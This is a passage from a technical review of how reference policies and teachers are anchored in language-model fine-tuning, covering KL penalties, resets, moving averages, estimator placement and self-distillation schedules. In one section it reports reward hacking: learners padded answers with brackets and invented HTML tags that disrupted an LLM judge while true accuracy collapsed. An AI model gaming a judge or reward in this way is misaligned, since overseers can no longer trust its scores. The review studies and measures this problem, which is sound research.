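Resets added 16 points for the smaller model in each family and 8 for Pythia 2.8B, but nothing for Qwen 1.5B, which already did well with a frozen reference. The gains are large, but the table doesn't show how much results varied between random seeds. Oddly, Pythia 1B scored higher than Pythia 2.8B when both used resets. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that resets also need many more gradient steps.

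TR-DPO brought almost no benefit here, in contrast to Gorbatovski and colleagues' results. Ackermann and colleagues speculate that this is because DPO has no reward model, so there are no reward model errors for a better training path to avoid. Differences in the judge and training settings could also explain the discrepancy.

Resets weaken the penalty, since k rounds at β have the same optimum as one round at β/k, but this does not seem to fully explain the gains. When the team tested this with Pythia 1B, resets gave higher gold scores than every fixed β they tried. After 1,200 steps, a run with β = 0.3 and resets had about the same proxy score as runs with a frozen reference and β = 0.06, but a much higher gold score.

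They also kept the reference frozen and used β/i in round i, so that each round had the same theoretical optimum as the corresponding round with resets. This schedule did better than a constant β but worse than resets. Part of the benefit of resets therefore seems to come from starting with a strong penalty and loosening it, which doesn't require a moving reference.

The runs did not end with the same policy and gold score, so they cannot all have reached the shared optimum. The path of training must have affected the result.

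### Flat regions and reward-model accuracy

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gain to flatter regions of the proxy reward, where they expect fewer exploits. To check this, they tracked the length of the gradient, sharpness (the largest fall in proxy reward among 32 random changes to the weights), and the proxy's error on pairs of the learner's current responses labeled by the gold model, all during a Pythia 1B run with resets.

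After each reset the gradient grew and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, all three quantities fell, so the next round began in a region where the proxy was more accurate. The proxy stayed the same throughout, and only the responses it scored changed.

Most of the improvement came after the reward had stopped rising, which suggests that rounds should be long. The team found that longer intervals generally gave better gold scores for a given divergence, and chose 200 steps because 400 took too much compute. But in Huang and colleagues' small theoretical problem, resetting every 10 steps was much faster than resetting every 100. The reward in that problem was the true objective, so there were no flaws in it to exploit and only speed mattered.

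The mathematical part of the argument gives a lower limit on the proxy's error. Suppose two responses are within a distance δ of each other, and the true reward changes by at most L per unit of distance. Their true rewards then differ by at most Lδ, so a proxy gap larger than K, with K above Lδ, must be partly wrong. If a share P of the learner's response pairs have such a gap, the proxy's average loss on preference labels exceeds the best possible loss by at least

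2 × (σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² × P.

With K = 3, Lδ = 0.5 and P = 10%, the excess is at least 0.022 nats, compared with a loss of 0.693 for random guessing. The bound covers only errors that come from sharp changes in score.

The measurements during the Pythia run are correlational, so they don't prove that flatness causes the gain. Gradient regularisation is a more direct test. It removes the reference model and penalises the squared length of the gradient, estimated by taking a second gradient after a small change to the weights. On a Qwen 0.5B summariser, strong regularisation reduced the proxy's error on the learner's responses below its starting level, which neither the KL penalty nor resets did. This makes the link between flatness and accuracy more credible, but it doesn't show that resets work mainly by increasing flatness.

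### General instructions and language-model judges

The advantage of resets mostly disappeared on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano labelled the preference data and also judged the finished models against reference responses.

| Method | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularisation | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
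| KL penalty, frozen reference | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty, resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole 1.5B pipeline three times, including the starting model and reward model. The frozen reference reached 25.1%, 27.6% and 38.5% (average 30.4%), and resets reached 22.3%, 27.1% and 42.4% (average 30.6%). Changing the starting model and reward model moved the results by up to 20 points, far more than changing the reference did. Gradient regularisation averaged 32.6%, though resets beat it in the third repetition, which had the most accurate reward model.

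These runs lasted only 500 or 1,000 steps, and the team stopped them early when the win rate on training prompts peaked. With a reset every 200 steps, a 500-step run allows at most two resets. The resets may therefore have had too little time to help, but a team with a fixed computing budget would face the same limit.

The clearest reward hacking occurred when a language model was the judge. The learners answered school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that could see the correct answers scored their responses from 1 to 5. Ackermann and colleagues also checked the responses with a fixed rule, so they knew the true accuracy.

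| Training | 0.5B, judge | 1.5B, judge | 0.5B, rule | 1.5B, rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No regularisation | 20.7% | 1.9% | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty, frozen reference | 24.2% | 55.5% | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 75.7% |

Without regularisation, the judge's scores rose while true accuracy collapsed, falling from 37.5% to 1.9% in the 1.5B model. Learners filled their answers with unnecessary brackets and invented HTML tags, which disrupted the judge's scoring. A frozen reference prevented the collapse in the larger model. In the smaller one, it slowed the rise in the judge's scores but improved final accuracy by only 3.5 points, about the size of the variation between seeds.

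When a rule supplied the reward, the frozen reference lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points and the larger one's by almost nothing. The team hadn't tuned β for these tasks, so a weaker penalty might have lowered the scores less. Unfortunately, they didn't test resets with the judge, since a moving reference would be most likely to lead the learner into an exploit when the judge is hackable.

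### A moving-average reference

Zhang and Ba studied tasks with checkable answers, where a higher reward normally means a better answer. Their experiments therefore test whether a moving reference helps learning, but provide little evidence about overoptimisation. In the main experiment, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters learned to use a search engine before answering questions. The figures are average accuracies over seven question sets.

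| Training | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 5.9% |
| GRPO, frozen reference | 31.2% |
| GRPO, moving-average reference | 34.8% |
| Moving average and Top-k KL, learner first | 36.4% |
| Moving average and Top-k KL, reference first | 42.3% |
| Moving average and Top-k KL, learner first, with extra term | 42.5% |

Top-k KL is a new way to calculate the penalty. The usual estimate uses only the token the learner sampled. Zhang and Ba's version computes the divergence exactly for the most likely tokens (32 in most runs) and estimates the rest from one additional sample. This gives the learner much more information at each position, as in distillation. The extra term in the last row moves some probability away from the most likely tokens.

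The moving reference accounts for 3.6 of the 11.3 points gained. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions that require several searches, it raised accuracy only from 27.4% to 27.7%, while the full method reached about 40%. Zhang and Ba's headline improvement of 35.6% combines the two changes, so it doesn't isolate the anchor's effect. In a separate sweep, the moving average beat a frozen reference when both used Top-k KL, which suggests that the anchor's contribution isn't due only to the older estimator.

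The anchor in these runs moves very slowly because Zhang and Ba used η = 0.99 and updated the average only once every 10 steps. It trails a steadily moving learner by about 1,000 steps, and after 500 steps the original weights still make up 61% of the average. This is much closer to a frozen reference than the two-step lag that worked best for Gorbatovski and colleagues. The penalty was also weak (β = 0.001), but training collapsed when Zhang and Ba removed it.

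A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with a moving anchor averaged 52.8% over six mathematics test sets, against 50.3% with a frozen reference. Zhang and Ba credit the anchor in their discussion, but they label the results with the name they use for the anchor and Top-k KL together, so it is unclear how much of the 2.5-point gain came from the anchor. The model also solved a larger share of problems at least once in 16 attempts, so the gain didn't come from concentrating on answers it could already find easily.

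WARP, which also uses a moving-average reference, did badly in the search experiment, averaging 10.6%. Zhang and Ba attribute this to its penalty, which is applied to whole responses. With such a penalty, the learning signal for each token includes the divergence of every token after it, which adds a lot of noise in a long chain of reasoning. A token-level penalty includes only the divergence at each token's own position. However, WARP was designed for preference training, and comparing complete methods on a different kind of task can't isolate why it failed.

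### When the penalty isn't the intended one

The comparisons so far assume that the program applies the penalty in its formula. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, show that many training programs don't. Two estimators of the KL divergence are common. For a sampled token with probability π under the learner and ρ under the reference, they are

K1 = ln(π/ρ) and K3 = ρ/π − 1 − ln(ρ/π).

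Both estimates give the correct divergence on average, but training uses the gradient, which may still be wrong. Some programs subtract the estimate from the reward, while others add it to the loss (the quantity that training minimises) and differentiate it directly.

In the two-response example from the beginning, the reference gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and the learner gives them 0.9 and 0.1. A correct penalty should pull the learner back towards B. The table gives the average pull on the log odds of A for β = 1, and what Shah and colleagues saw when they trained language models.

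| Estimator and placement | Pull on A | Training of language models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| K1 in the reward (correct) | −0.198 | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | +0.202 | Collapse |
| K3 in the loss | −0.400 | Stable |

K1 in the loss has no effect on average and only adds noise. K3 in the reward pushes the learner further from the reference. K3 is never negative, so it can't raise the reward for the neglected response B. Its penalty is 2.39 for B and only 0.14 for A, so the learner neglects B even more. K3 in the loss, the version that GRPO made popular, pulls in the right direction but follows the gradient of the reversed divergence, with the reference as the first argument.

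Shah and colleagues compared the two stable versions on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, using the same reference and β = 0.05. After training on mathematics, the model trained with K1 in the reward scored 64.0% on a mathematics test and 64.7% on college biology, while the one trained with K3 in the loss scored 61.3% and 52.5%. Changing the estimator can thus affect results as much as many of the reported changes to the anchor.

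This result seems to conflict with Zhang and Ba's advice, because K1 in the reward penalizes the whole response, and they blame that kind of penalty for WARP's failure. Shah and colleagues' comparison is better controlled because it changes only the penalty. But it doesn't include anything like Top-k KL, so an accurate token-level penalty could still be the best choice.

Ackermann and colleagues put the standard estimate from TRL, an open-source training library, in the loss. That is probably K3, and if so, resets are no longer exactly equivalent to a lower β. In the two-response example where the reference gives the better response a probability of 0.1, five rounds at β = 1 under the reversed divergence raise that probability to 0.93, but one round at β = 0.2 raises it only to 0.82. Resets still beat every fixed β in their sweep, so the finding doesn't depend on the equivalence. But if the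 equivalence isn't exact, the argument that only the path of training can explain the difference is weaker.

Resets may also help by limiting how large the estimator's gradients become. If the reference gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the learner now gives it 0.001, K3 in the loss multiplies that token's gradient by 500 whenever the learner samples it. Just after a reset, the factor is 1. Nobody seems to have tested how much of the benefit of a moving reference comes from this effect. Testing it would require repeating the comparison with a correct gradient.

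The table below sets out the main comparisons. A dash means that the result doesn't isolate the effect of the reference.

| Method | Anchor rule | Task | Result against a frozen reference, unless noted | True objective measured? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO with KL penalty (Gao and colleagues) | Frozen | General instructions | Same gold score at each divergence as with no penalty | Gold model as stand-in |
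| Elastic Reset | Learner returns to its own average, which restarts from the original | Translation, film reviews | Better trade-off of score and drift than earlier methods | Task score and drift |
| TR-DPO (Gorbatovski and colleagues) | Resets or moving average | Summaries, dialogue, general instructions | Usually better, with some losses | No, GPT-4 as judge |
| TR-DPO (Ackermann and colleagues) | Resets | Summaries | Within 2 points either way | Gold model as stand-in |
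| GRPO with resets (Ackermann and colleagues) | Reset every 200 steps | Summaries | 8 to 16 points better in three cases, level in one | Gold model as stand-in |
| GRPO with resets (Ackermann and colleagues) | Resets | General instructions | No reliable difference | GPT-4.1 Nano, which also labelled the data |
| GRPO without regularisation (Ackermann and colleagues) | None | Mathematics with a model as judge | 3.5 and 53.6 points worse | Yes, checked answers |
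| GRPO with moving average (Zhang and Ba) | η = 0.99, updated every 10 steps | Questions with a search engine | 3.6 points better | Yes, checked answers |
| WARP (Zhang and Ba) | Moving average | Questions with a search engine | — (20.6 points below GRPO) | Yes, checked answers |
| K1 in the reward against K3 in the loss (Shah and colleagues) | Same reference for both | Mathematics and science | — (K1 2.7 to 12.2 points better on the two tests above) | Yes, checked answers |

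## Experiments with frozen, averaged and refreshed teachers

A teacher, unlike a reference policy, supplies the training signal itself. Computer-vision researchers studied how to update the teacher several years before language-model researchers did.

In *Mean teachers are better role models* (2017), Tarvainen and Valpola trained image classifiers with very few labels. The classifier, or student, learned both from the labels and by matching the predictions of a teacher, whose weights were a moving average of the student's. The two saw the same images with different random noise. With 250 labelled photographs of house numbers, the error rate was 4.35%, lower than an earlier method achieved with 1,000 labels.

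*Bootstrap your own latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020), usually called BYOL, trained an image network without labels. The network saw one distorted version of an image and predicted how a moving average of itself would represent another. The team then measured how accurately a simple classifier could use the resulting features to label ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Accuracy was 72.5% when the target was a moving average with an update rate of 1%, 18.8% when it was a frozen, randomly initialised network, and 0.3% when it was the current network.

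In *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (2020), Chen and He showed that the slow copy was not essential. Their method, SimSiam, used the current network as its own target and reached 67.7% accuracy. It needed a gradient block, which makes training treat the target's output as fixed and adjust only the network's prediction of it. Without the block, accuracy fell to 0.1%, because the network could satisfy the objective by giving every image the same representation. The slow copy still had some value, since BYOL, which uses one, was about 3 points ahead after long training.

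Some classifiers keep adjusting themselves to unlabelled images after deployment, for example as the weather changes. In *RDumb* (2023), Press, Schneider and colleagues tested methods for doing this on long streams of gradually changing images. All but one eventually did worse than a classifier that never adapted. A simple alternative, which returned the classifier to its original weights every 1,000 steps, matched or beat them all. CoTTA, one of the methods that failed, used a moving-average teacher and reset a few randomly chosen weights to their original values at each step.

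### How self-distillation works

On-policy self-distillation of a language model also uses a copy of the learner and a gradient block. In Robert and Qader's description, the student first generates an answer y to a problem x. The teacher, whose prompt also contains the extra information c, then computes next-token probabilities at each position in that answer. The program adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities, computed without c, closer to the teacher's, and no gradient reaches the teacher.

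For an answer of N tokens, a common form of the loss is

L = (1/N) × Σₙ KL(p_T(· | x, c, y₍<n₎) ‖ p_S(· | x, y₍<n₎)),

where p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities and y₍<n₎ is the part of the answer before position n. Some methods reverse the order of the divergence, and others use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model with a mixture of the two.

Suppose the student has just written a line of algebra and gives "Wait" a probability of 0.4 and "So" a probability of 0.6. The teacher, whose prompt shows that the line is correct, gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence at this position is 0.226 nats. The gradient on each token's score is the student's probability minus the teacher's, which is 0.3 for "Wait" and −0.3 for "So". Training therefore lowers the score of "Wait" and raises that of "So" by the same amount.

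The method also works outside language. In *PE-OPSD* (Lin, Cai and colleagues, 2026), the student is an image generator given a short prompt, and the teacher is a moving average of the student given a more detailed version of that prompt. The loss is the squared difference between the changes the two models would make to a partly finished image.

### Why updating the teacher can compound an effect

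*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) shows that self-distillation is equivalent to reinforcement learning with an implied reward. The reward for an answer is the logarithm of the factor by which the extra information multiplies the answer's probability. This connects teacher schedules to the earlier results on resetting a reference policy.

Let h(v) be the amount by which the extra information raises or lowers the log-probability of token v, before renormalising. A student that fully matches a frozen teacher applies this change once. Each later copy of the student into the teacher applies it once more, so after k rounds

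pₖ(v) ∝ p₀(v) × exp(k × h(v)),

provided that each round converges and h stays the same. In the example above, the extra information divides the odds of "Wait" by six. A student with a frozen teacher ends at 10%. A second round takes it to 1.8% and a third to 0.3%.

A frozen teacher's influence on the student fades as the student catches up. If the teacher is replaced with a fresh copy of the student at every step, its influence lasts for as long as the extra information it receives changes the model's predictions. Whether that helps depends on what the information makes more likely, which may be better reasoning or the confidence of a model that has already seen the answer.

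In practice h changes as the weights change, so the formula gives a tendency and can't predict a particular run.

### A comparison of twelve schedules

In *When Should the Teacher Move?*, Guo, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-8B on 1,890 multiple-choice chemistry questions and tested it on 210 others. The teacher also received another correct answer that the student had written to the same question, or other feedback if there was none. The loss was the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The table gives average accuracy over 16 answers per question after 100 steps, and the student's entropy, which is higher when the student spreads its probability over more tokens.

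| Teacher | Accuracy | Final entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copied every step | run stopped at step 16 | 0.49 |
| Copied every 2 steps | 22.5% | 5.23 |
| Copied every 3 steps | 67.3% | 3.66 |
| Copied every 4 steps | 65.6% | 4.01 |
| Copied every 5 steps | 65.3% | 3.55 |
| Copied every 8 steps | 59.6% | 2.64 |
| Copied every 10 steps | 66.9% | 0.84 |
| Copied every 20 steps | 62.9% | 0.70 |
| Copied every 50 steps | 75.5% | 0.42 |
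| Frozen | 69.7% | 0.17 |
| Moving average, update rate 10% | 64.5% | 2.25 |
| Moving average, update rate 4% | 71.3% | 1.86 |

When the student was copied into the teacher at every step, answers passed 8,000 tokens by step 10. When it was copied every 2 steps, training looked normal for much longer, until the average answer grew from about 2,600 tokens at step 87 to 6,700 at step 88. It then stayed near the limit of 8,192. Guo and colleagues call this reference collapse. The teacher is so close to the student that it can no longer correct the student's drift.

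They attribute the success of the 50-step schedule to what they call isolation periods, during which the teacher doesn't change and so can't absorb the student's temporary errors. To rule out the teacher's age as the explanation, they set the moving average's rate to 4% so that both teachers had the same average age, about 24 steps. The moving average scored 4 points less and had a higher, less steady entropy.

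The sweep, which ran each schedule once, only modestly supports this explanation. If isolation were the main factor, accuracy should rise with the interval, but copying every 20 steps did worse than copying every 3, and every interval from 3 to 20 steps scored below the frozen teacher. The 50-step run also used only two teachers in its 100 steps, the original model and the copy from step 50, so its advantage comes from a single refresh.

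Entropy may be more informative than accuracy. Runs that refreshed the teacher every 3 to 5 steps had reasonable accuracy at step 100, but they were spreading probability over far more tokens than the run that refreshed it every 50 steps, which suggests that they were becoming unstable.

### Longer training and gated refresh

Copying the model into the teacher every 50 steps had been the best schedule, but it became the worst when Guo and colleagues extended training to 300 steps. Accuracy fell from 74.4% at step 187 to zero at step 189 and never recovered. The model had started producing repetitive text, and later refreshes copied that behaviour into the teacher. Training with this schedule collapsed in all three chemistry runs, between steps 189 and 230, and in all three biology runs, between steps 120 and 170.

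Guo and colleagues blame the collapse on the refresh at step 150, when the student's entropy was unusually high. They call the failure state-oblivious collapse because the refresh schedule doesn't depend on the student's condition. The collapse came almost 40 steps after the refresh, which makes the cause hard to establish from the training curve alone. In a control run, the team kept the teacher in use at step 100 frozen until step 300, and accuracy finished at 76.5%, so long training by itself didn't cause the collapse.

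The moving-average teacher failed more slowly because a single bad step can contribute only 4% of the new teacher. Errors still accumulate as the teacher follows the student. In the chemistry run, accuracy reached 79.8% and then fell to 71.3%, while entropy rose to 3.0.

Their remedy is to refresh the teacher only when the student appears to have improved. Every 5 steps, the program checks three conditions:

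- at least 30 steps have passed since the last refresh;
- the average training reward over the last 5 steps is at least 0.05 higher than at the last refresh;
- the longest recent answer is less than 3.2 times the average length.

If all three conditions hold, the program copies the student into the teacher. Some game-playing systems have used a similar test before replacing an older player.

In the main chemistry run, the gate refreshed the teacher at steps 45, 85 and 130. The reward at the third refresh was 0.844, so a fourth required a reward of 0.894, which the student never reached. The teacher stayed frozen for the remaining 170 steps, during which accuracy rose from 75.2% to 80.6%. A run with the teacher frozen from the start finished at 72.5%.

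Removing the reward condition allowed six refreshes, and accuracy fell to zero at step 218. Removing the 30-step minimum resulted in twelve refreshes and a final score of 73.1%. Removing the length check resulted in one extra refresh and a score of 77.1%.

Unlike a timetable, the gate's reward condition limits the number of refreshes. Rewards here lie between 0 and 1, and each refresh requires a gain of 0.05, so there will always be fewer than 20 refreshes, however long training lasts. The anchor must eventually become frozen, which limits how many times the effect of the extra information can compound.

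Guo and colleagues fixed the gate's settings using the 100-step chemistry runs, then used them unchanged on three other tasks.

| Task | Copied every 50 steps, final | Moving average, final | Gated, final | Gated, best during training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemistry | 0% | 71.3% | 80.6% | 80.9% |
| Biology | 0% | 47.1% | 48.5% | 57.3% |
| Physics | 67.0% | 66.0% | 70.3% | 73.5% |
| Tool use | 46.7% | 48.1% | 53.6% | 64.3% |

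The gated teacher had the best final score on every task, and none of its runs collapsed. But it still fell from its peak by about 9 points on biology and about 11 on tool use. The moving average came close to the gated teacher's peak on all four tasks, scoring 79.8%, 56.9%, 72.8% and 64.1%. A team that could recognise the best checkpoint and stop there would gain little from the gate.

The gate also depends on a reliable reward. In these tasks, the program compared each answer with a known correct one. If the student had exploited a flawed reward, its higher score would have met the reward condition, and the gate would have allowed the exploit to be copied into the teacher.

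### Four other comparisons

*Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence for keeping the teacher fixed between updates. The paper is mainly about forgetting across tasks, but it also compares teachers during mathematics training. Scores were averaged over five tests: two of mathematics and one each of science, logic and general knowledge.

| Teacher | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Average of five tests |
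| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 32.7% | 67.4% |
| Frozen | 56.4% | 71.9% |
| Moving average, update rate 5% | 34.4% | 65.3% |
| Moved 40% towards the student at intervals | 55.0% | 71.8% |
| Replaced by the student at intervals | 57.5% | 72.9% |

Wang and colleagues chose the 40% move to match ten steps of the 5% moving average, so both teachers move the same distance towards the student and have almost the same average age, about 19 steps. The only difference is that the 40% teacher stays still between moves, and it scored 6.5 points higher. This comparison is a better-controlled test of isolation than the chemistry sweep. Full replacement beat a frozen teacher by only about 1 point, so updating the teacher at all mattered much less than avoiding continuous updates.

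Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, also preferred a frozen teacher for mathematics. When they trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which already reasons at length, self-distillation made it worse even with a frozen teacher. A moving-average teacher with a 5% update rate made the decline steeper. They describe a feedback loop in which the student learns to sound more confident, then becomes a teacher whose answers are even more confident.

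Shenfeld and colleagues, who gave the teacher expert demonstrations, found the opposite. Training with a frozen teacher was stable but gave consistently worse results than training with a moving average, because the frozen teacher didn't reflect what the student had learned. Using the current student as teacher made training diverge. In their main experiments they searched over update rates of 1%, 2% and 5%, the last of which had done badly in the mathematics studies.

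In *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), every tested way of updating the teacher beat keeping it frozen, and copying the student into the teacher at every step did best. They trained Qwen3-8B on 14,717 mathematics problems with worked solutions and turned off its extended reasoning mode. The student also learned from shorter versions of its own answers that a checker had accepted.

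| Teacher | Step 50 | Best checkpoint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen | 41.0% | 41.0% |
| Copied every 30 steps | 49.2% | 60.0% |
| Copied every 20 steps | 57.6% | 63.3% |
| Copied every 10 steps | 60.8% | 63.5% |
| Moving average, update rate 30% | 60.7% | 65.0% |
| Moving average, update rate 50% | 63.3% | 64.5% |
| Moving average, update rate 70% | 62.8% | 65.4% |
| Copied every step | 61.3% | 66.0% |

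Among the three periodic schedules, more frequent copying gave higher accuracy at step 50. The 30-step run had a frozen teacher until its first refresh, by which point it had reached 41.4%, about the same as the fully frozen run's best result. Later teachers raised its accuracy to 60%. Yin and colleagues ran each schedule only once and warn against reading much into small differences, but the 25-point gap between the frozen teacher and the best schedule is too large to dismiss for that reason. The gap also doesn't depend on the shortened answers, since without them a frozen teacher reached 48.0% and copying every step reached 65.8%.

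### Why the results disagree

The table below puts the five sets of results together. A dash means that there was no such comparison.

| Study | Task | Frozen | Moving average (update rate) | Periodic copies | Copied every step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guo and colleagues, 100 steps | Chemistry | 69.7% | 71.3% (4%), 64.5% (10%) | 59.6% to 75.5%, for intervals of 3 to 50 steps | Failed |
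| Wang and colleagues | Mathematics | 71.9% | 65.3% (5%) | 72.9% | — |
| Kim and colleagues | Mathematics | Better | Worse (5%) | — | — |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | New skills and facts | Worse | Better (1% to 5%) | — | Diverged |
| Yin and colleagues | Mathematics | 41.0% | 64.5% to 65.4% (30% to 70%) | 60.0% to 63.5% | 66.0% |

The starting model already had the skill, which partly explains the last row. Before training, Qwen3-8B scored 62.1% on the same problems with its reasoning mode on and 19.5% with it off. Training mostly taught the model to do with reasoning off what it could already do with reasoning on. A frozen teacher works from the weaker mode throughout, while an updated teacher can use whatever the student has recovered. Results at other sizes fit this account. The 4-billion-parameter model reached 61.9% after training, close to the 60.0% it scored with reasoning on. The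 smallest model reached only 26.9%, well short of the 36.9% it scored with reasoning on.

However, a hidden skill can't be the whole explanation. The model that Wang and colleagues trained also had much to gain in competition mathematics, since training with a frozen teacher raised its score from 32.7% to 56.4%. With a moving-average teacher, it lost nearly all of that gain.

The collapse of the 50-step schedule shows that training length matters, but model size matters too. Yin and colleagues trained models of several sizes for up to 200 steps. Their 8-billion-parameter model finished within 2 points of its peak. Their smallest, with 1.7 billion parameters, peaked at 26.9% at step 50 but scored only 1.5% at step 200, when its average answer had reached the length limit. This resembles the runaway answer length in the chemistry runs. A trial on one model size could therefore be misleading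 about how long a schedule stays safe on another.

Update rates can't be compared directly across these studies. The fastest moving averages did well in the last row, while much slower ones did badly in mathematics elsewhere. Within a single set-up, slower was often better. Wang and colleagues got their best overall mathematics results with a rate of 1% and their worst with 5%. The difference between the teacher's behaviour and the student's depends on the size of each step as well as the lag in steps. Yin and colleagues adjusted only a small set of added weights and clipped each gradient to a tenth of Guo and colleagues' limit, so refreshing the teacher at every step may have changed it less in their runs. Researchers could test this by reporting the KL divergence between the old and new teachers, with the same prompt, at each refresh.

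Part of the disagreement may come from the loss rather than the teacher's schedule. When Yin and colleagues switched to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, accuracy was 18.0%, slightly below the untrained model's. The chemistry experiments used that divergence throughout.

There is good evidence that the task affects which teacher works best. Using the same method across tasks, Wang and colleagues found that students trained on science questions scored 72.3% with a 5% moving-average teacher and 69.5% with a frozen one. The frozen teacher gave better results on the corresponding tests for mathematics, tool use and programming. Kim and colleagues suggest that the important difference is how varied the problems are. The chemistry set they examined has only six main types of question, so a student can do well with short, confident answers, while their mathematics set has about 14,000 varied problems.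 When they trained on 128 problems or fewer, self-distillation quickly reached high training scores with much shorter answers, but its results on unfamiliar problems suffered. Yet Yin and colleagues also used thousands of varied problems, and they got the best results by updating the teacher fastest.

### What the extra information makes more likely

The teacher's extra information is the most convincing explanation for the contrast between these two mathematics studies. Kim and colleagues counted words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "check", which often mark where a model reconsiders its reasoning. Their model used 182.5 of these words per answer on its own, but only 8.8 when the prompt contained a full solution. Average answer length fell from 13,054 tokens to 1,873. When the prompt contained only the short final part of a solution, without the reasoning before it, the model still used 159.8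 of these words per answer.

Losing those words hurt the model's performance. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers that it had written with a solution in view, its score on the 2024 AIME fell from 54.8% to 20.2%. It scored 51.0% when fine-tuned instead on 800 correct answers that it had written without seeing a solution. In another experiment, they penalised the words directly during reinforcement learning. This also lowered performance, though by less than self-distillation did.

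In Yin and colleagues' experiments, the extra information had a slight effect in the opposite direction. They looked at points in incorrect answers where the model had begun to reconsider. On problems from the 2026 AIME, the untrained student gave the next word an average probability of 29.1%, and the teacher gave it 37.2%. By step 20 of training the figures were 60.0% and 64.0%, and by step 50 they were 81.0% and 81.3%. A student that exactly matched the original teacher would have stopped at 37.2%.

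This fits a compounding effect, in which each update of the teacher amplifies the change caused by the extra information, whether that makes the model reconsider more often or hesitate less. The evidence is still indirect, because one team counted words in complete answers and the other measured probabilities at chosen points in incorrect answers.

Differences between the two teams' prompts could account for the opposite effects. Kim and colleagues put a correct solution in the user's message and asked the model to solve the problem correctly. Yin and colleagues put the solution in the model's earlier text, followed by an instruction to solve the problem in its own way. When Yin and colleagues moved the solution to the user's message, accuracy with a teacher copied at every step fell from 66.0% to between 56.2% and 61.7%, depending on the order of the prompt. This teacher still beat a frozen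 one in every format, so the prompt affects the size of the benefit but doesn't explain all of it.

Results from Gemma-4-12B, a model from another family, make the prompt look more important. The model scored 56.2% before training. With an updated teacher and the solution in its own earlier text, it reached 63.6%. With the solution in the user's message, the best scores were 55.8% and 54.3%, so training did not improve on the original score even though the teacher was updated along with the student.

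The source of the teacher's extra information may also matter. In the chemistry experiments, the teacher's prompt usually included an answer that the student had just written, so the student's habits could reach the teacher even while the teacher's weights were frozen. Shenfeld and colleagues used demonstrations from outside the model, which prevents this, but their training still diverged when they copied the student's weights into the teacher at every step. Their students also picked up phrases that the teacher used because its prompt contained a demonstration or a source text. Some answers began with "Based on the text..." although the student's prompt contained no text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss largely solved this.

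### Comparisons that are still missing

Robert and Qader suggest that the logarithmic effect of the extra information on each token could predict which kinds of information will damage a student. They found no study that had tested such a prediction. The obvious experiment is to measure the effect on words of reconsideration before training, then train with several kinds of information, using teachers that are frozen, updated periodically or updated continuously. Existing work covers only parts of this. Yin and colleagues varied the position of one kind of information, and Kim and colleagues varied its amount but tested a moving teacher only in a separate comparison.

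Robert and Qader also cite a comparison of different kinds of information given to a teacher, in which the teacher was a stronger model. On a set of exam questions, the score was 63.0% with no extra information, 59.5% when the teacher saw the final answer, and 71.3% when it saw step-by-step hints. It would be useful to know whether this ranking holds when the teacher is a changing copy of the student.

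The review recommends four controls: a teacher given empty or random information, equal compute, tests on problems published after the model's training data, and a repeat on models outside the Qwen family. The first matters especially for Qwen, because even random training signals have raised its scores on some benchmarks. Most of the schedule comparisons above use Qwen models or models built from them. None of the comparisons includes a run in which the teacher changes on the same schedule but has nothing useful in its prompt. Such a run would separate the effect of the schedule from that of the information.

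## What anchoring preserves: measurements of abilities and safety behaviour

Most of the comparisons so far scored a model on the task it was trained for. Other experiments test abilities and habits that the training data don't cover. Researchers call the loss of earlier abilities forgetting, and have mostly studied it by comparing reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce stored answers.

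### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning. They then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge, programming and instruction-following. They tried dozens of settings for each method to compare models with equal scores on the new task. Reinforcement learning left the benchmark scores almost unchanged. When supervised fine-tuning matched its new-task scores, the benchmark scores fell, and in mathematics they fell sharply even for a small gain on the new task.

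The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained one, measured only on prompts from the new task. This would be useful if it held generally, because nobody can test every ability of a language model. The most precise evidence comes from a toy problem in which a small image network learned to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even digit, so many different policies were equally good. The team measured how much the network forgot about classifying pictures of clothing. A quadratic function of the divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% in the language-model experiments.

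These figures are for the divergence with the starting model as its first argument. The usual penalty puts the learner first, and that version did nearly as well in the toy problem, with an R² of 0.93. Measures of how far the weights had moved reached an R² of only 0.34 to 0.58.

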